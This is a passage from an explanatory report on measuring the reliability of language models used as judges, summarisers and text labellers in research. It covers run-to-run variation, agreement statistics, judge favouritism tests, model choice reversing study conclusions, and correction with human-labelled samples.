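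The study defined minority opinions in two ways. For each of two questions, it collected 1,000 new opinions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. It also used a program to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as one from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha, even if the people who wrote them did not think they were unusual. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%, but both were less well represented than other opinions.

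Across all ten questions, the unusual opinions scored lower than the rest with every model. The average gap ranged from 0.031 for the fairest model to 0.040 for the least fair. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only about 0.001. A gap of 0.04 is more than half the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models, which was 0.07.

All 18 models share 0.031 of the gap, so comparing them with one another would reveal very little of the problem. Someone who replaced the least fair summariser with the fairest would see the gap shrink by 0.009 and might conclude that the choice of model hardly matters to minorities. Similarly, if five models summarise the car debate and all omit the one speaker who raised access for disabled drivers, their summaries will agree about which objections came up. Models tend to share errors in other tasks too, so their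 agreement is not evidence that a summary is complete.

A shared gap can also come from how it is measured. One trained model scored all 18 summarisers, and it may give unusual opinions low scores even when a summary includes them. The random groups do not rule this out, because they were mostly ordinary opinions. A useful test would be to add an unusual opinion to a summary and check whether that opinion's score rises as much as an ordinary opinion's does when it is added.

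A summary can leave out opinions without being unfair. One page can't hold everything in 300 opinions, and a policymaker may not need every detail. Whether an omission matters depends on what the summary is for. A researcher who wants to know how many people support a ban can do without a rare argument, but one who wants to list every objection can't.

The only way to find an omission that all models share is to start from the transcript. A researcher can take a random sample of speeches, including some from the middle of the debate, and look for each speaker's position in the summary. Checking each sentence of the summary against the transcript would catch misrepresentations, but it would miss any speaker the summary leaves out.

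## How can one test whether two models agree on the same material?

A test of whether two models agree also has to compare each model's verdicts across repeated runs on the same material, because a model can change its verdict between runs. The evidence in this section comes from single answers, exam essays, academic papers and companies' calls with investors. None of it comes from debates, but the same method works for them.

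### A test in four steps

1. Give both models the same transcripts, prompt and scale.
2. Run each model several times without changing anything.
3. Swap the order of the sides in the prompt and repeat the runs.
4. Compare the disagreement between the models with the disagreement between runs of one model.

Both models have to read the same transcripts, because a debater's speeches also vary from one run to the next. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) measures separately how much a judge's verdicts change when it rereads the same response, and how much the results change when the tested model answers the same prompt again. A researcher who generated a new debate for each judge could not separate these two effects, and might mistake a better speech for a more generous judge.

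It also helps to use a single hosting company for each model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three judges each assessed the same 200 cases in four runs. Gemma ran almost entirely on one company's servers, and its results had a standard deviation of 0.011, or about two cases. DeepSeek's calls went to ten companies, and its standard deviation was 0.024, or about five cases. Three judges are too few to show that the hosting caused the difference, but recording the host is easy.

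*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much a single judge's verdicts vary when it repeats the same comparison. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, a judge departed from its own majority verdict in 13.6% of runs. The instability was concentrated in a few questions. Each judge gave the same verdict in all 50 runs for about 30% of the questions, but for 28%, more than a fifth of the runs went against the majority. The order of the answers also changed from run to run, so these figures combine chance with order bias. Running the second and third steps of the test separately avoids this.

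Two runs of the same judge differ more than 13.6% of the time. If 14% of runs go against the majority on a question, two runs will differ with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%. Yagubyan calculated that, on average, it takes 11 runs for their majority verdict to match that of 50 runs with 95% probability, and 15 for the least stable questions. The answers in each pair were about equally good, so debates with a clear winner should need fewer runs.

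Repeated runs are still needed at temperature 0, because that setting reduced the inconsistency in this experiment but did not remove it. It can also hide close decisions, since a judge that leans 55 to 45 towards Pro may name Pro nearly every time. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases, so a second prompt is worth testing after the comparison with the original is complete.

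For the last step, a simple subtraction is enough when the judges name winners:

excess disagreement = disagreement between the models − average disagreement between two runs of the same model

Suppose the X judge and the Y judge disagree on 25 of 100 debates about banning cars. The X judge's two runs differ on 8 debates and the Y judge's two runs differ on 12, an average of 10. The excess disagreement between the judges is then 25 minus 10, or 15 percentage points.

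If the X judge names Pro in a debate with probability p and the Y judge does so with probability q, the expected excess after the subtraction is (p − q)². This is zero when the two probabilities are equal, however much each judge's verdicts vary between runs. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, single runs of the two judges would disagree 42% of the time, but the excess would be only 9 percentage points, and with enough runs the majority verdict of both judges would usually be Pro. Comparing majority verdicts as well shows whether the difference between the models affects who wins.

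For scores, the researcher can compare the standard deviation across repeated runs of one judge with the standard deviation across different judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one judge score the same answers ten times and found a typical standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the criterion. Across three different judges, it was 0.100 to 0.221. If the causes of variation are independent, their variances (the squared standard deviations) add up. Random variation between runs then accounts for about 18% of the variance between judges for faithfulness to the source, and about 6% for the criterion on which the judges differed most. More runs would therefore have removed little of the disagreement.

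### What each measure shows

Different measures of agreement can give opposite impressions of the same scores. Suppose the X judge gives five opening speeches 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points out of 10. The table uses invented scores to compare this judge with three others.

| Other judge's scores | Identical scores | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Rank correlation | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
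| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | +2 |
| 4, 3, 5, 7, 6 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0 |

Percent agreement counts only exact matches, so a difference of one point is treated the same as a difference of six. It suits verdicts better than scores, but even for verdicts it includes agreement by chance.

Weighted kappa takes the size of each difference into account:

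weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The version of weighted kappa in the table measures disagreement by squared differences. In the top row, every pair of scores differs by 2, so the observed disagreement is 2² = 4. The disagreement expected by chance is 8, which is the average squared difference when each of the X judge's scores is paired with each of the other judge's scores. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 4/8 = 0.50.

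Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but calculates chance disagreement from all the judges' scores pooled together. It works for any number of judges, for categories as well as scores, and when some judges have skipped some items. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 22 models that marked Thai bar-exam essays reached an alpha of 0.56 on 15 marks. These models evidently shared a reading of the essays, since on the disputed marks they sided with two of the three human examiners against the third. Only one other model leaned toward the third examiner.

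Differences in leniency and differences in ranking both lower alpha, as they do weighted kappa. The lenient judge in the top row therefore has the lowest values on both measures. Sternlicht and colleagues found the same pattern with kappa in strong judges of debate speeches.

Rank correlation does not measure differences in leniency or spread. The judge in the bottom row has a perfect rank correlation, but its scores would make the gap between the best and worst speeches look twice as large. The mean difference measures only leniency, and in the middle row it is zero because the judge's higher and lower scores cancel out. Reporting rank correlation, mean difference and each judge's standard deviation together would distinguish all three cases.

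Measured agreement also depends on whether the researcher compares the models' overall rankings or their individual verdicts. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges ranked models on legal tasks almost identically, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.913. Those rankings are based on averages over many answers, so individual disagreements largely cancel out. Two judges could rank ten debaters in the same order and still name different winners in many debates.

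Agreement also looks higher when the two sides of a comparison share judges. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* compared each pair of its three judges with the full panel and found the same verdict on 78% to 89% of the statements, with kappas of 0.58 to 0.77. Each pair supplies two of the panel's three votes, so some of this agreement is automatic.

### When nearly all verdicts are the same

Lopsided verdicts lower kappa even when percent agreement stays the same. In *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), two people looked at 101 pairs of chatbot answers and decided whether each of ten traits was relevant to each pair. They agreed 90% of the time on both "is more factually correct" and "ends with a follow-up question", but kappa was 0.61 for the first trait and 0.25 for the second. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 74% for the first and 87% for the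 second.

In both rows below, two judges agree on 90 of 100 debates, but in the bottom row Pro wins nearly all of them.

| Both name Pro | Both name Con | Judges differ | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 88 | 2 | 10 | 90% | 0.23 |

The low kappa in the bottom row is informative. If the ten disagreements split evenly, each judge named Con in seven debates, and the judges agreed on only two of them. This matters much more to a researcher studying the debates that Con won than to one who only wants to know which side usually wins. Publishing the counts lets readers decide whether the disagreement matters for their purpose.

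Kappa also depends on how the researcher records the verdicts. Suppose the X debater wins 90 of 100 debates according to each judge, and the judges' verdicts are otherwise unrelated. The judges will agree on about 82 debates. If the researcher records the name of the winning debater, chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. If the debaters took sides at random and the researcher records "Pro" or "Con", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. Kappa based on names measures whether the judges agree about which debates the X debater lost, while kappa based on sides also counts their agreement that the X debater is better. Either choice can be reasonable, but kappas from the two methods are not comparable.

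Findeis and colleagues faced an extreme case of this problem. In one set of labels they compared, the preferred answer always came from the same model and was always in the same position in the data. Ordinary kappa was therefore zero or undefined for all 400 combinations of model and trait, regardless of the judge's choices. They set chance agreement at 50% instead, because the judge received the answers in random order.

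### Seven models and 1,946 earnings calls

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) compared seven models on transcripts of earnings calls, which are much longer than a single answer. On these calls, a company's managers discuss its results and take questions from financial analysts. They used the managers' answers from 1,946 calls by large US companies in 2024, which averaged about 3,900 words per call. These calls are closer to a debate than most material in this field because people speak under questioning, but nobody argues the other side.

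The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. All received the same prompts at temperature 0 and scored each call on thirteen measures, including sentiment, uncertainty about the company's future, the clarity of the managers' answers, and signs of cultural values such as integrity.

For each measure, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between every pair of models. The mean over all pairs and measures was 0.52. They then divided the variation in scores into three parts:

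score = overall average + transcript effect + model's leniency + model's reaction to that transcript

The transcript effect is the part of a call's score that the models share. The reaction is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, such as one model's unusually low score for a particular call. Each model scored each call only once, so the reaction also includes any random variation between runs. The table shows results for five of the measures and the average across all thirteen.

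| Measure | Mean rank correlation | Transcript | Leniency | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 21% | 62% | 17% |
| Clarity of answers | 0.53 | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 13% | 59% | 28% |
| Share of specific words | 0.23 | 4% | 68% | 28% |
| Average of all thirteen | 0.52 | 34% | 33% | 32% |

On average, differences between calls that the models agreed on accounted for only about a third of the variation. When scoring uncertainty, the models mostly used different parts of the scale but ranked the calls fairly similarly. More of their disagreement on clarity was about which managers had answered clearly. Models that score debaters on clarity could likewise disagree about which debaters were clear.

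Claude and Qwen gave more than 99% of the calls a political-risk score of zero, while the other five models gave 12% to 42% of them a nonzero score. The researchers left Claude's and Qwen's scores out of the political-risk results, which probably makes the models look more alike than they were.

In one call, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. GPT-4o mini cited the tariffs and gave a political-risk score of 0.75. Qwen also mentioned them but gave a score of 0. Boustanifar and Mansouri take this as a sign that the models define political risk differently. However, the prompt listed tariffs as an example of political risk, so Qwen may instead have failed to apply the definition it was given.

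### How many models make a reliable score?

Averaging several models' scores reduces the effect of any one model. How much it helps depends on whether the researcher needs to rank the transcripts or to know the level of each score. Let T, L and R be the shares of variation due to the transcript, leniency and reaction, and let k be the number of models:

reliability of rankings = T / (T + R/k)

reliability of levels = T / (T + L/k + R/k)

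Both range from 0 to 1. The formula for rankings leaves out leniency because every model scores every transcript, so a lenient model raises all the scores equally. Leniency matters when a researcher relies on the scores' absolute levels, such as when counting how many speeches score above 0.7 or comparing scores from studies that used different models.

The average shares are T = 34.4, L = 33.4 and R = 32.2. With a single model, the reliability of rankings is 34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2) = 0.52, and the reliability of levels is 34.4 / 100 = 0.34. With seven models, the results are:

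rankings: 34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2/7) = 0.88

levels: 34.4 / (34.4 + 33.4/7 + 32.2/7) = 0.79

The single-model figure for rankings is also the expected correlation between two models picked at random, so it matches the mean rank correlation of 0.52. Boustanifar and Mansouri report slightly lower averages for seven models, 0.84 and 0.72, because they applied the formulas to each measure before averaging the results.

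One can also use the formulas to calculate how many models a study needs. With the average shares, reaching a reliability of 0.80, a demanding but common standard, takes four models for rankings and eight for levels. The number depends heavily on the measure. Sentiment requires only one model for rankings and two for levels, while integrity would require nine for rankings and 28 for levels.

Neither formula measures validity. If all the models make the same mistake about a call, that mistake counts as part of the transcript effect and raises both reliabilities. The calculation also treats the models as a random sample of those a researcher might have used. Several versions of one developer's model would probably share more of their reactions than a random sample would, so adding them would help less than the formulas predict.

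### Confidence, explicit rules and explanations

In the earnings-call study, asking the models how sure they were did not help identify the unreliable scores. About 30% of all scores had a stated confidence of exactly 0.80. Keeping only the calls on which both models in a pair were at least as confident as usual lowered the mean rank correlation from 0.52 to 0.48, and stricter cut-offs lowered it further.

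The fall does not prove that confident models disagree more. The models were most confident about climate and political risk when they gave a score of zero, and when nearly all scores are identical, the correlation is low even if the models barely differ. A better check is to compare each model's confidence with its distance from the average of all seven. The correlation between the two was only −0.08, so confidence was almost useless for identifying models that were far from the average.

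Explicit rules did not guarantee agreement either. The prompt told the models to calculate the share of specific words by counting those in seven categories, including names, dates and sums of money, and dividing by the total number of words. This measure had the lowest correlation of all, 0.23, compared with 0.54 for a looser measure of how specific the answers were.

Much of the problem was that the models miscounted words. Their totals ranged from a tenth of the true number to more than double it, and DeepSeek, according to its output, estimated its total by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, the correlation rose to 0.47. The models also differed in what they counted, with a median of 12 specific items per call for GPT-4o mini and 100 for Gemini. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model shouldn't do the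 counting, though the case it makes against detailed codebooks is weak. A researcher who wants to know how many objections a debater answered could have the model list them and then count them with a program.

The models also justified each score in a sentence or two, and these justifications were only moderately similar. For sentiment, on which the models agreed best, the average similarity in meaning was 0.69 on a scale where 1 means identical. The models may have reached the same score for different reasons, or a single model might cite different passages each time it runs. The study did not measure how similar two justifications from the same model would be, so the differences between models are hard to interpret, as they are for verdicts.

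If the models disagreed because some calls were ambiguous, people should have disagreed about the same calls. The researchers compared the models' disagreement with five measures of how analysts and investors reacted, including the spread of analysts' forecasts and the volume of trading, and found no significant relationship. But they averaged the models' disagreement over all thirteen measures, so they could have missed ambiguity about one topic.

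### Different models, different regression results

To see whether the choice of model affects research findings, Boustanifar and Mansouri tested how well each model's scores predicted the company's share price around the time of the call. They ran the same regression for every model and measure. The coefficients below show the change in market-adjusted return, in percentage points, when a score rose by one standard deviation.

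| Measure | Lowest coefficient | Highest coefficient | Statistically significant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +0.9 (Qwen) | +1.4 (Gemini) | All seven models |
| Uncertainty | −1.1 (Claude) | −0.4 (Gemini and DeepSeek) | All seven models |
| Climate risk | −0.4 (Qwen) | +0.2 (Mistral) | Qwen only |
| Clarity of answers | −0.1 (Qwen and DeepSeek) | +0.3 (Llama) | Llama only |

For sentiment and uncertainty, every model would lead a researcher to the same basic conclusion, although the estimated size of the effect would differ. For climate risk, a researcher using Qwen would report that discussing the risk is associated with a fall in the share price, while one using any other model would report no clear effect.

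In the paper's results, the coefficients for several measures have different signs depending on the model, but no measure has a significant positive result with one model and a significant negative result with another. The results therefore do not quite support the paper's conclusion that three researchers with different models could find a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect for the same measure. The more realistic danger is that one model produces a finding that the others do not. With nearly 90 regressions, one or two such findings could arise by chance.

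Newer models agreed more closely on some measures. In September 2026, the researchers rescored 250 of the calls with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rank correlation between the OpenAI and Google models rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment, from 0.68 to 0.73 for clarity and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the share of specific words. The newer models also counted words much more accurately. In the main study, these two developers' models had already agreed more than the average pair, so a new comparison of all seven families might show more disagreement than this one.

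### The judge-swap test

Agreement measures do not show whether a judge favours its own family. For that, the researcher can have a second judge score the same texts and check whether the gap between the judges depends on who wrote them. This extends the column comparisons that Awuni and colleagues used by adding authors related to neither judge as a baseline:

partiality = gap between the judges on the X family's texts − gap between the judges on unrelated texts

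Each gap is the X judge's score minus the other judge's score. Leniency affects both gaps equally, so it cancels out.

Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) used such a test to check their judge in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*. They had models read academic papers and draw graphs of what causes what. Their main judge, DeepSeek v3.2, might have favoured graphs by DeepSeek R1, so Gemini 3 Flash scored some of the same graphs. The table shows the average difference between the two judges.

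| Author of the graphs | Number of graphs | Difference between the judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 292 | 0.128 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 214 | 0.114 |
| QwQ 32B | 89 | 0.122 |

The difference between the two judges' scores was nearly the same for every author, as it would be if one judge were more lenient. It was at most 0.014 larger for DeepSeek R1 than for an unrelated author, which could easily be chance, since the differences for individual graphs had a standard deviation of 0.09. The paper contradicts itself about which judge gave the higher scores, but this doesn't affect the conclusion, because partiality would make the difference vary by author.

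Findeis and colleagues report results that are harder to interpret. They measured 40 traits in ten models by comparing each model's answers to 500 prompts with GPT-4o's. Gemini 2.5 Flash decided which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then labelled the same pairs. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive politeness score means that a model was more polite than GPT-4o. The table shows the average politeness scores for each family.

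| Family that wrote the answers | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.07 | −0.33 | 0.40 |
| Claude | −0.18 | −0.30 | 0.12 |
| GPT | −0.11 | −0.41 | 0.30 |

The Gemini judge rated the GPT models, which belong to neither judge's family, 0.30 higher than the Claude judge did. It rated the Gemini models 0.40 higher, so only 0.10 of that gap could be favouritism towards its own family. The gap for the Claude models was 0.18 smaller than for the GPT models, as we would expect if the Claude judge favoured its own family.

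Averaged over all 40 traits, the differences from the baseline were small, at +0.025 for the Gemini models and −0.016 for the Claude models, both in the direction that favouritism would produce. The differences on individual traits were larger, typically 0.11 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude, but they went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. A researcher who studied only one trait could therefore reach a different conclusion after changing judges.

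The largest difference, 0.54, was on whether an answer "provides conclusions without full reasoning", and it shows a limit of the test. The Gemini judge gave all ten models scores close to zero, from −0.01 to 0.05, while the Claude judge's scores ranged from −0.46 to 0.58. The difference arose because the Gemini judge's scores barely varied, not because it rated its own family unusually highly. The subtraction removes a constant gap between judges but not a difference in spread. Findeis and colleagues treat favouritism as only one possible cause, since two judges may also understand a trait differently in a way that happens to suit one family's style.

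Disagreement between two judges can also be compared with the variation within one judge's results. In one such comparison, the two judges' rankings of ten models had a median correlation of 0.83 across traits. When the data from a single judge were resampled, the correlation was 0.93. Changing the judge therefore lowered the correlation by about 0.10, rather than the 0.17 implied by comparing 0.83 with a perfect correlation of 1.00.

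In a debate, an unrelated debater can serve as the baseline. In one version of the car debate described earlier, the X judge scored the X debater 10 points higher than the Y judge did, and the Y debater 6 points higher. Those scores were not enough to tell which judge was biased. Both judges could also score a debater from an unrelated family, Z, on the same motion.

| X judge's score minus Y judge's score for the Z debater | Likely explanation |
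|---|---|
| 6 points | The X judge adds 4 points for the X debater |
| 8 points | Each judge adds 2 points for its own family's debater |
| 10 points | The Y judge adds 4 points for the Y debater |

These explanations assume that neither judge is biased for or against Z and that neither marks down the other judge's family. Using debaters from several unrelated families would make the first assumption safer, because a judge is unlikely to favour them all equally. Each debater should also argue both sides of many motions, as in the earlier tests.

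## When does a change of model change a study's conclusion?

Two analysts that disagree about many debates can still support the same finding, while a few disagreements can be enough to reverse it. In the earnings-call regressions, the models gave the same basic result for sentiment but not for climate risk. Whether the conclusion changes depends largely on whether an analyst's errors differ between the groups that a study compares. The evidence in this section comes from interviews, essays, news reports, social media posts and exam answers, not from debates.

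### One-sided errors

Suppose a researcher wants to know which side makes more arguments in debates about banning cars. The table shows the correct counts for four invented debates and the counts from two analysts.

| Debate | Correct: Pro | Correct: Con | Analyst A: Pro | Analyst A: Con | Analyst B: Pro | Analyst B: Con |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
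| 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Each analyst gets four of the eight counts wrong. Analyst A's errors go in both directions and cancel out, so Con still leads by one argument. Analyst B misses two Con arguments in every debate, which puts Pro ahead by one. If it had missed only one per debate, the sides would have appeared equal. If the sides had been equal, its errors would have created a lead for Pro. An analyst that missed two arguments on each side in every debate would get all eight counts wrong but still find the correct difference between the sides.

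Random errors do more harm when the analyst sorts texts into two categories, because they shrink the difference between groups. Suppose 60% of Pro speeches and 40% of Con speeches cite evidence, and the analyst mislabels 15% of speeches at random. It will label 57% of Pro speeches as citing evidence (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15) and, by the same calculation, 43% of Con speeches. The gap falls from 20 points to 14. A study can therefore miss a small effect, though random errors rarely produce a false one.

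Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated both kinds of error with 10,000 patient records. The question was whether a new drug caused more adverse reactions than an existing one, and the true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabels 15% of records at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% of reactions to the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
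| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% of reactions to the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators gave worse estimates than the careless one, and their estimates were off in opposite directions. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to produce this result, so the simulation shows that higher accuracy does not guarantee a better estimate, but it does not show how often real models err in this way.

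### Published studies with a new analyst

An early example is *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), which uses 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) and two Llama 2 models then applied 19 of the same codes, with detailed instructions and four worked examples for each.

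ChatGPT's labels were right 91% of the time, but its errors depended on who was speaking. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to have low educational ambitions for their child. With ChatGPT's labels, the estimated difference reversed and was no longer significant. According to ChatGPT's labels, parents also had significantly lower educational ambitions when the eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' labels did not support this result.

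The models also applied most codes too often. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about three times as common in ChatGPT's. Small models that Ashwin and colleagues trained on the sociologists' labels were 97% accurate, and their errors were linked to the interviewees' characteristics for only one of the 19 codes.

These language models are long out of date. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), some of the 46 models tested agreed with human experts at an alpha of at least 0.80, the usual standard for reliable coding. But high agreement does not rule out one-sided errors, as the simulated annotators show, so researchers would still need to check whether the errors fall mostly on one group.

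Yang and Wang repeated two published studies with eight models with downloadable weights. One was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in the United States. When human graders scored the pupils' social studies essays, the estimated effect of the programme was 0.44. The estimate was also positive with all eight models, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. A school district using any of these models would conclude that the programme works, but the choice of model might change whether the district thinks it is worth the money.

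Noisy scoring could explain why all the model estimates are too low, if the effect is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, but it doesn't explain the differences between models. If noise were the only problem, the model that agreed best with the human graders should have come closest to their estimate. gpt-oss-120B agreed best with the graders (correlation 0.73), yet Gemma-3-27B (0.65) came closer to their estimate.

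The other study tested whether Russian state television gives officials credit for good economic news. With the original labels, from paid online workers, officials were about 24 percentage points more likely to be credited for good news than blamed for bad news. Labels from two OpenAI models reproduced this result, but labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed it. Gemma and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news items, so the models were probably applying different criteria for attributing news to an official.

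Models with similar benchmark scores can still disagree on many questions. Yang and Wang compared models that scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and found that pairs of them gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. Kim and colleagues found that models share many errors, but this much disagreement could still change a study's results.

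### How often does the conclusion change?

Two reanalyses are too few to show how common the problem is. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested for it on 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and news articles. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it.

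Eighteen models labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels. The table shows the results for some of the models and for labels assigned at random.

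| Source of labels | False positive | Missed effect | Reversed sign | Average error in size | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77.1% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 41.5% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 40.5% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | – | 52.6% |

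The false positive rate is a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference. The rates of missed effects and reversed signs are shares of the hypotheses for which the labels did show one. The overall risk is the sum of the three rates divided by two, which gives both groups equal weight. For GPT-4o, this is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2 = 31.2%. The error in size covers only the effects that a model detected with the right sign. Among these, just 2.7% of GPT-4o's estimates were within a tenth of the correct size.

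The false positive column is the most informative. Random labels produced false positives only 8% of the time, so GPT-4o's rate of 26% suggests that many of its errors were linked to the groups being compared. Part of the 26% came from results near the significance threshold. A difference with a p-value of 0.06 using human labels and 0.04 using a model's labels counts as a false positive, although the two results are nearly the same. The false positive rate approached 70% where the human p-value was close to 0.05. But errors were also common far from that threshold, and the overall estimates changed little when Baumann and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

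They also looked for factors that predict a wrong conclusion. Together, the factors explained only 15% of the variation, so a researcher could not have reliably predicted which results would be wrong. Whether the human labels showed a significant difference accounted for 57% of the explained variation, but a researcher without human labels can't know this. The task accounted for 21%, the distance from the significance threshold for 10%, and the accuracy of the labels for 8%.

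The choice of model added only 2.5%, and the style of the prompt well under 1%. These shares understate the effect of models and prompts, because both also affect the accuracy of the labels, which the analysis counted separately. Accurate labels did not guarantee a correct conclusion, however. In one task that used essays, some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure (weighted F1) but led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

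A dishonest researcher could also try many models and prompts and report only the most convenient result. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses without one. Chance would account for some of these, since each task had 90 or more combinations. Chance is a less likely explanation for the reversals, which were possible for 68% of the real differences. Choosing the models and prompts before seeing any results, and then reporting the results from all of them, would prevent this selective reporting.

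### Correction with a human anchor

If people label a random sample of the debates, a researcher can measure an analyst's average error and subtract it. Statisticians have long used this idea in surveys, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to results based on machine-learning models:

corrected result = analyst's average over all debates + average of (human label − analyst label) in the labelled sample

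Suppose two analysts label the same 2,000 debates about banning cars, using 1 if Pro won and 0 if Con won. Analyst C says that Pro won 60% of the debates, and analyst D says 45%, so they disagree about which side wins more often.

People then judge 200 randomly chosen debates from the set and name Pro in 94 of them. Analyst C named Pro in 118 of the same debates, or 24 more, so its correction is −24/200, or −12 percentage points. Analyst D named Pro in 90, or four fewer, so its correction is +2 points. The corrected results are 60 − 12 = 48% and 45 + 2 = 47%. The corrections reduce the gap between the analysts from 15 points to one.

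The price is a wider margin of error:

95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(variance of analyst labels / all debates + variance of (human − analyst) / labelled debates)

The second term usually dominates because the labelled sample is small. It depends on how often the analyst and the people disagree about individual debates, even when those disagreements cancel out. The table assumes that analyst C disagrees with the people on 40 of the 200 debates and analyst D on 20.

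| Method | Pro's share of wins | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst C, uncorrected | 60% | ±2.1 points |
| Analyst D, uncorrected | 45% | ±2.2 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 47% | ±6.9 points |
| Analyst C, corrected | 48% | ±6.3 points |
| Analyst D, corrected | 47% | ±4.9 points |

The narrow margins in the first two rows are misleading because they account for chance but not for the analyst's bias. After correction, neither analyst's results show that one side wins more often. Analyst C adds very little to the 200 human labels. If it disagreed with people on more than about 24% of the debates, the corrected result would be less precise than the human labels alone. Newer versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor analyst less weight. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping the model's probability for each category, not only its top choice, can also improve precision.

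Both corrected results rely on the same 200 human labels, so their close agreement is not independent confirmation. The labelled sample has to be random. If people labelled only the short debates, the correction would remove the analyst's error on short debates, which could differ from its error on long ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) also warns against using the same items to train a model and to correct it, because the model's errors will look too small. A researcher who has refined the prompt on the 200 debates should therefore label new ones for the correction.

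Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels, including two related corrections for regressions. Mixing human and model labels without a correction left the false positive rate at 30% or more. One of the corrections reduced it to about 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrections also widened the margins of error, which made real differences harder to detect and raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixtures.

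On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model had an overall risk of about 20%, which was better than every method that used a model. This may understate the value of correction in large studies, because many of the datasets had a few thousand texts or fewer, so 1,000 human labels covered much of them. A model is more useful when people can label only 1,000 of 500,000 parliamentary speeches.

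### A separate correction for each group

Applying the same correction to all debates does not remove an error that differs between groups. Suppose analyst C overstates Pro's share of wins by 20 points in debates in English and by 4 points in debates in French. Subtracting the average error of 12 points from both figures still leaves a false difference of 16 points between the languages. The researcher needs a random labelled sample from each language to estimate each error separately.

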